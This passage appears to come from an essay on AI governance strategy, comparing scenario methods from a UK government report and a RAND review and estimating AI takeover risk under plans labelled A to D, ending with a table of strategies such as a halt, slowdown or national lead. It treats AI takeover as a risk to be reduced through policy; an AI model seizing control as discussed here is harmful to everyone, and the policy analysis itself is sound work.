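Most work so far has only described possible futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out several and rates them on criteria such as capability, security and international cooperation. In one, the economy grows strongly, many people lose their jobs, and competition leads to neglect of safety. A minister can ask how a policy would fare in each scenario, but this is much less thorough than searching systematically for the conditions in which the policy fails.

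RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, recommends treating AGI forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for it because it is plausible and serious, without first agreeing on its probability. The review also recommends that forecasters say how the chances would change under different policies.

The review separates actions that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those whose value depends on when it arrives. Expert staff in government, the ability to test AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international talks are useful in any case. Strict safety rules for the near term make sense only if AGI may come soon. The right time to respond also depends on the issue. Security measures should be based on what AI systems can do in tests, and be in place before companies release them. Help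 for workers can start once effects on jobs are visible, but governments have to set up the programmes years earlier.

The review cautions against policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches a milestone. AI systems have already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed at any of them. People argued about what each milestone meant, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody had foreseen. The review therefore suggests events that should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. This avoids committing governments to a response that no longer fits, but it also lets them reconsider and then do nothing.

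These recommendations overlap with the first steps of Plan A, which include more transparency, more AI experts in government, and research on verification. These steps are attractive because people who disagree about the final strategy can all support them. But they don't settle whether to halt, slow down or race, and that choice may have to be made before people agree.

The AI Futures Project has its own test, called scenario scrutiny, which involves trying to write a detailed, believable story in which a policy proposal succeeds. The project thinks most proposals fail this test, so it wrote such a story for Plan A. This is a good way to find missing steps, but it covers only one future, while a simulation covers many in less detail. Krier also objected that a story can look more coherent than it is. The project did model the economy and secret AI projects, but the chances of success in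 its comparison of plans are still people's estimates.

Methods for sets of probabilities apply directly to those estimates if we treat each author as one member of the committee. The estimated takeover risk is 19% to 30% under Plan A and 45% to 90% under Plan D. These ranges don't overlap, so even interval dominance, the weakest rule for discarding options, rejects D in favour of A. It can't rank A against C, because Greenblatt's 20% estimate for C falls within the range for A.

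This result indicates which plan would be better if people could simply choose one, and the committee consists entirely of people who wrote Plan A. Adding someone who thinks the risk from a race is 2% would make the ranges overlap. Simulations would not remove that disagreement, but they could show what each side has to assume about alignment, verification and rival governments to reach its figure. No published study seems to have tested a halt, a slowdown and a race on the same large set of simulated futures yet.

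### The rule and the belief behind each strategy

Few of these proposals name a decision rule, so the table gives the rule that best fits each proposal's reasoning. It also gives the factual belief that would most undermine each strategy if false.

| Strategy | Decision rule that fits it | Factual belief it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | Avoid the worst case, at a cost people can accept | Alignment will take decades, and a ban on research can last that long |
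| Slowdown until 2040 | Maximise the probability of success, counting both takeover and tyranny as failures | Inspectors can find nearly all the chips, and the deal will last about ten years |
| National lead | Maximise the probability of success, given that rivals will not cooperate | Sabotage can hold rivals back without war, and the leader will then slow down |
| Company lead | Maximise the probability of success with the time available | A few months of extra safety work are enough to matter |
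| Rideout | Robust satisficing | Being first brings no lasting dominance, and countries can survive the shocks |
| Carrying on without a slowdown | Maximise expected value | The risk from AI is low, or delay would not reduce it much |
| Safety work inside racing companies | Choose the work that removes the most expected risk | Political support will stay weak, but small teams can still make a race safer |
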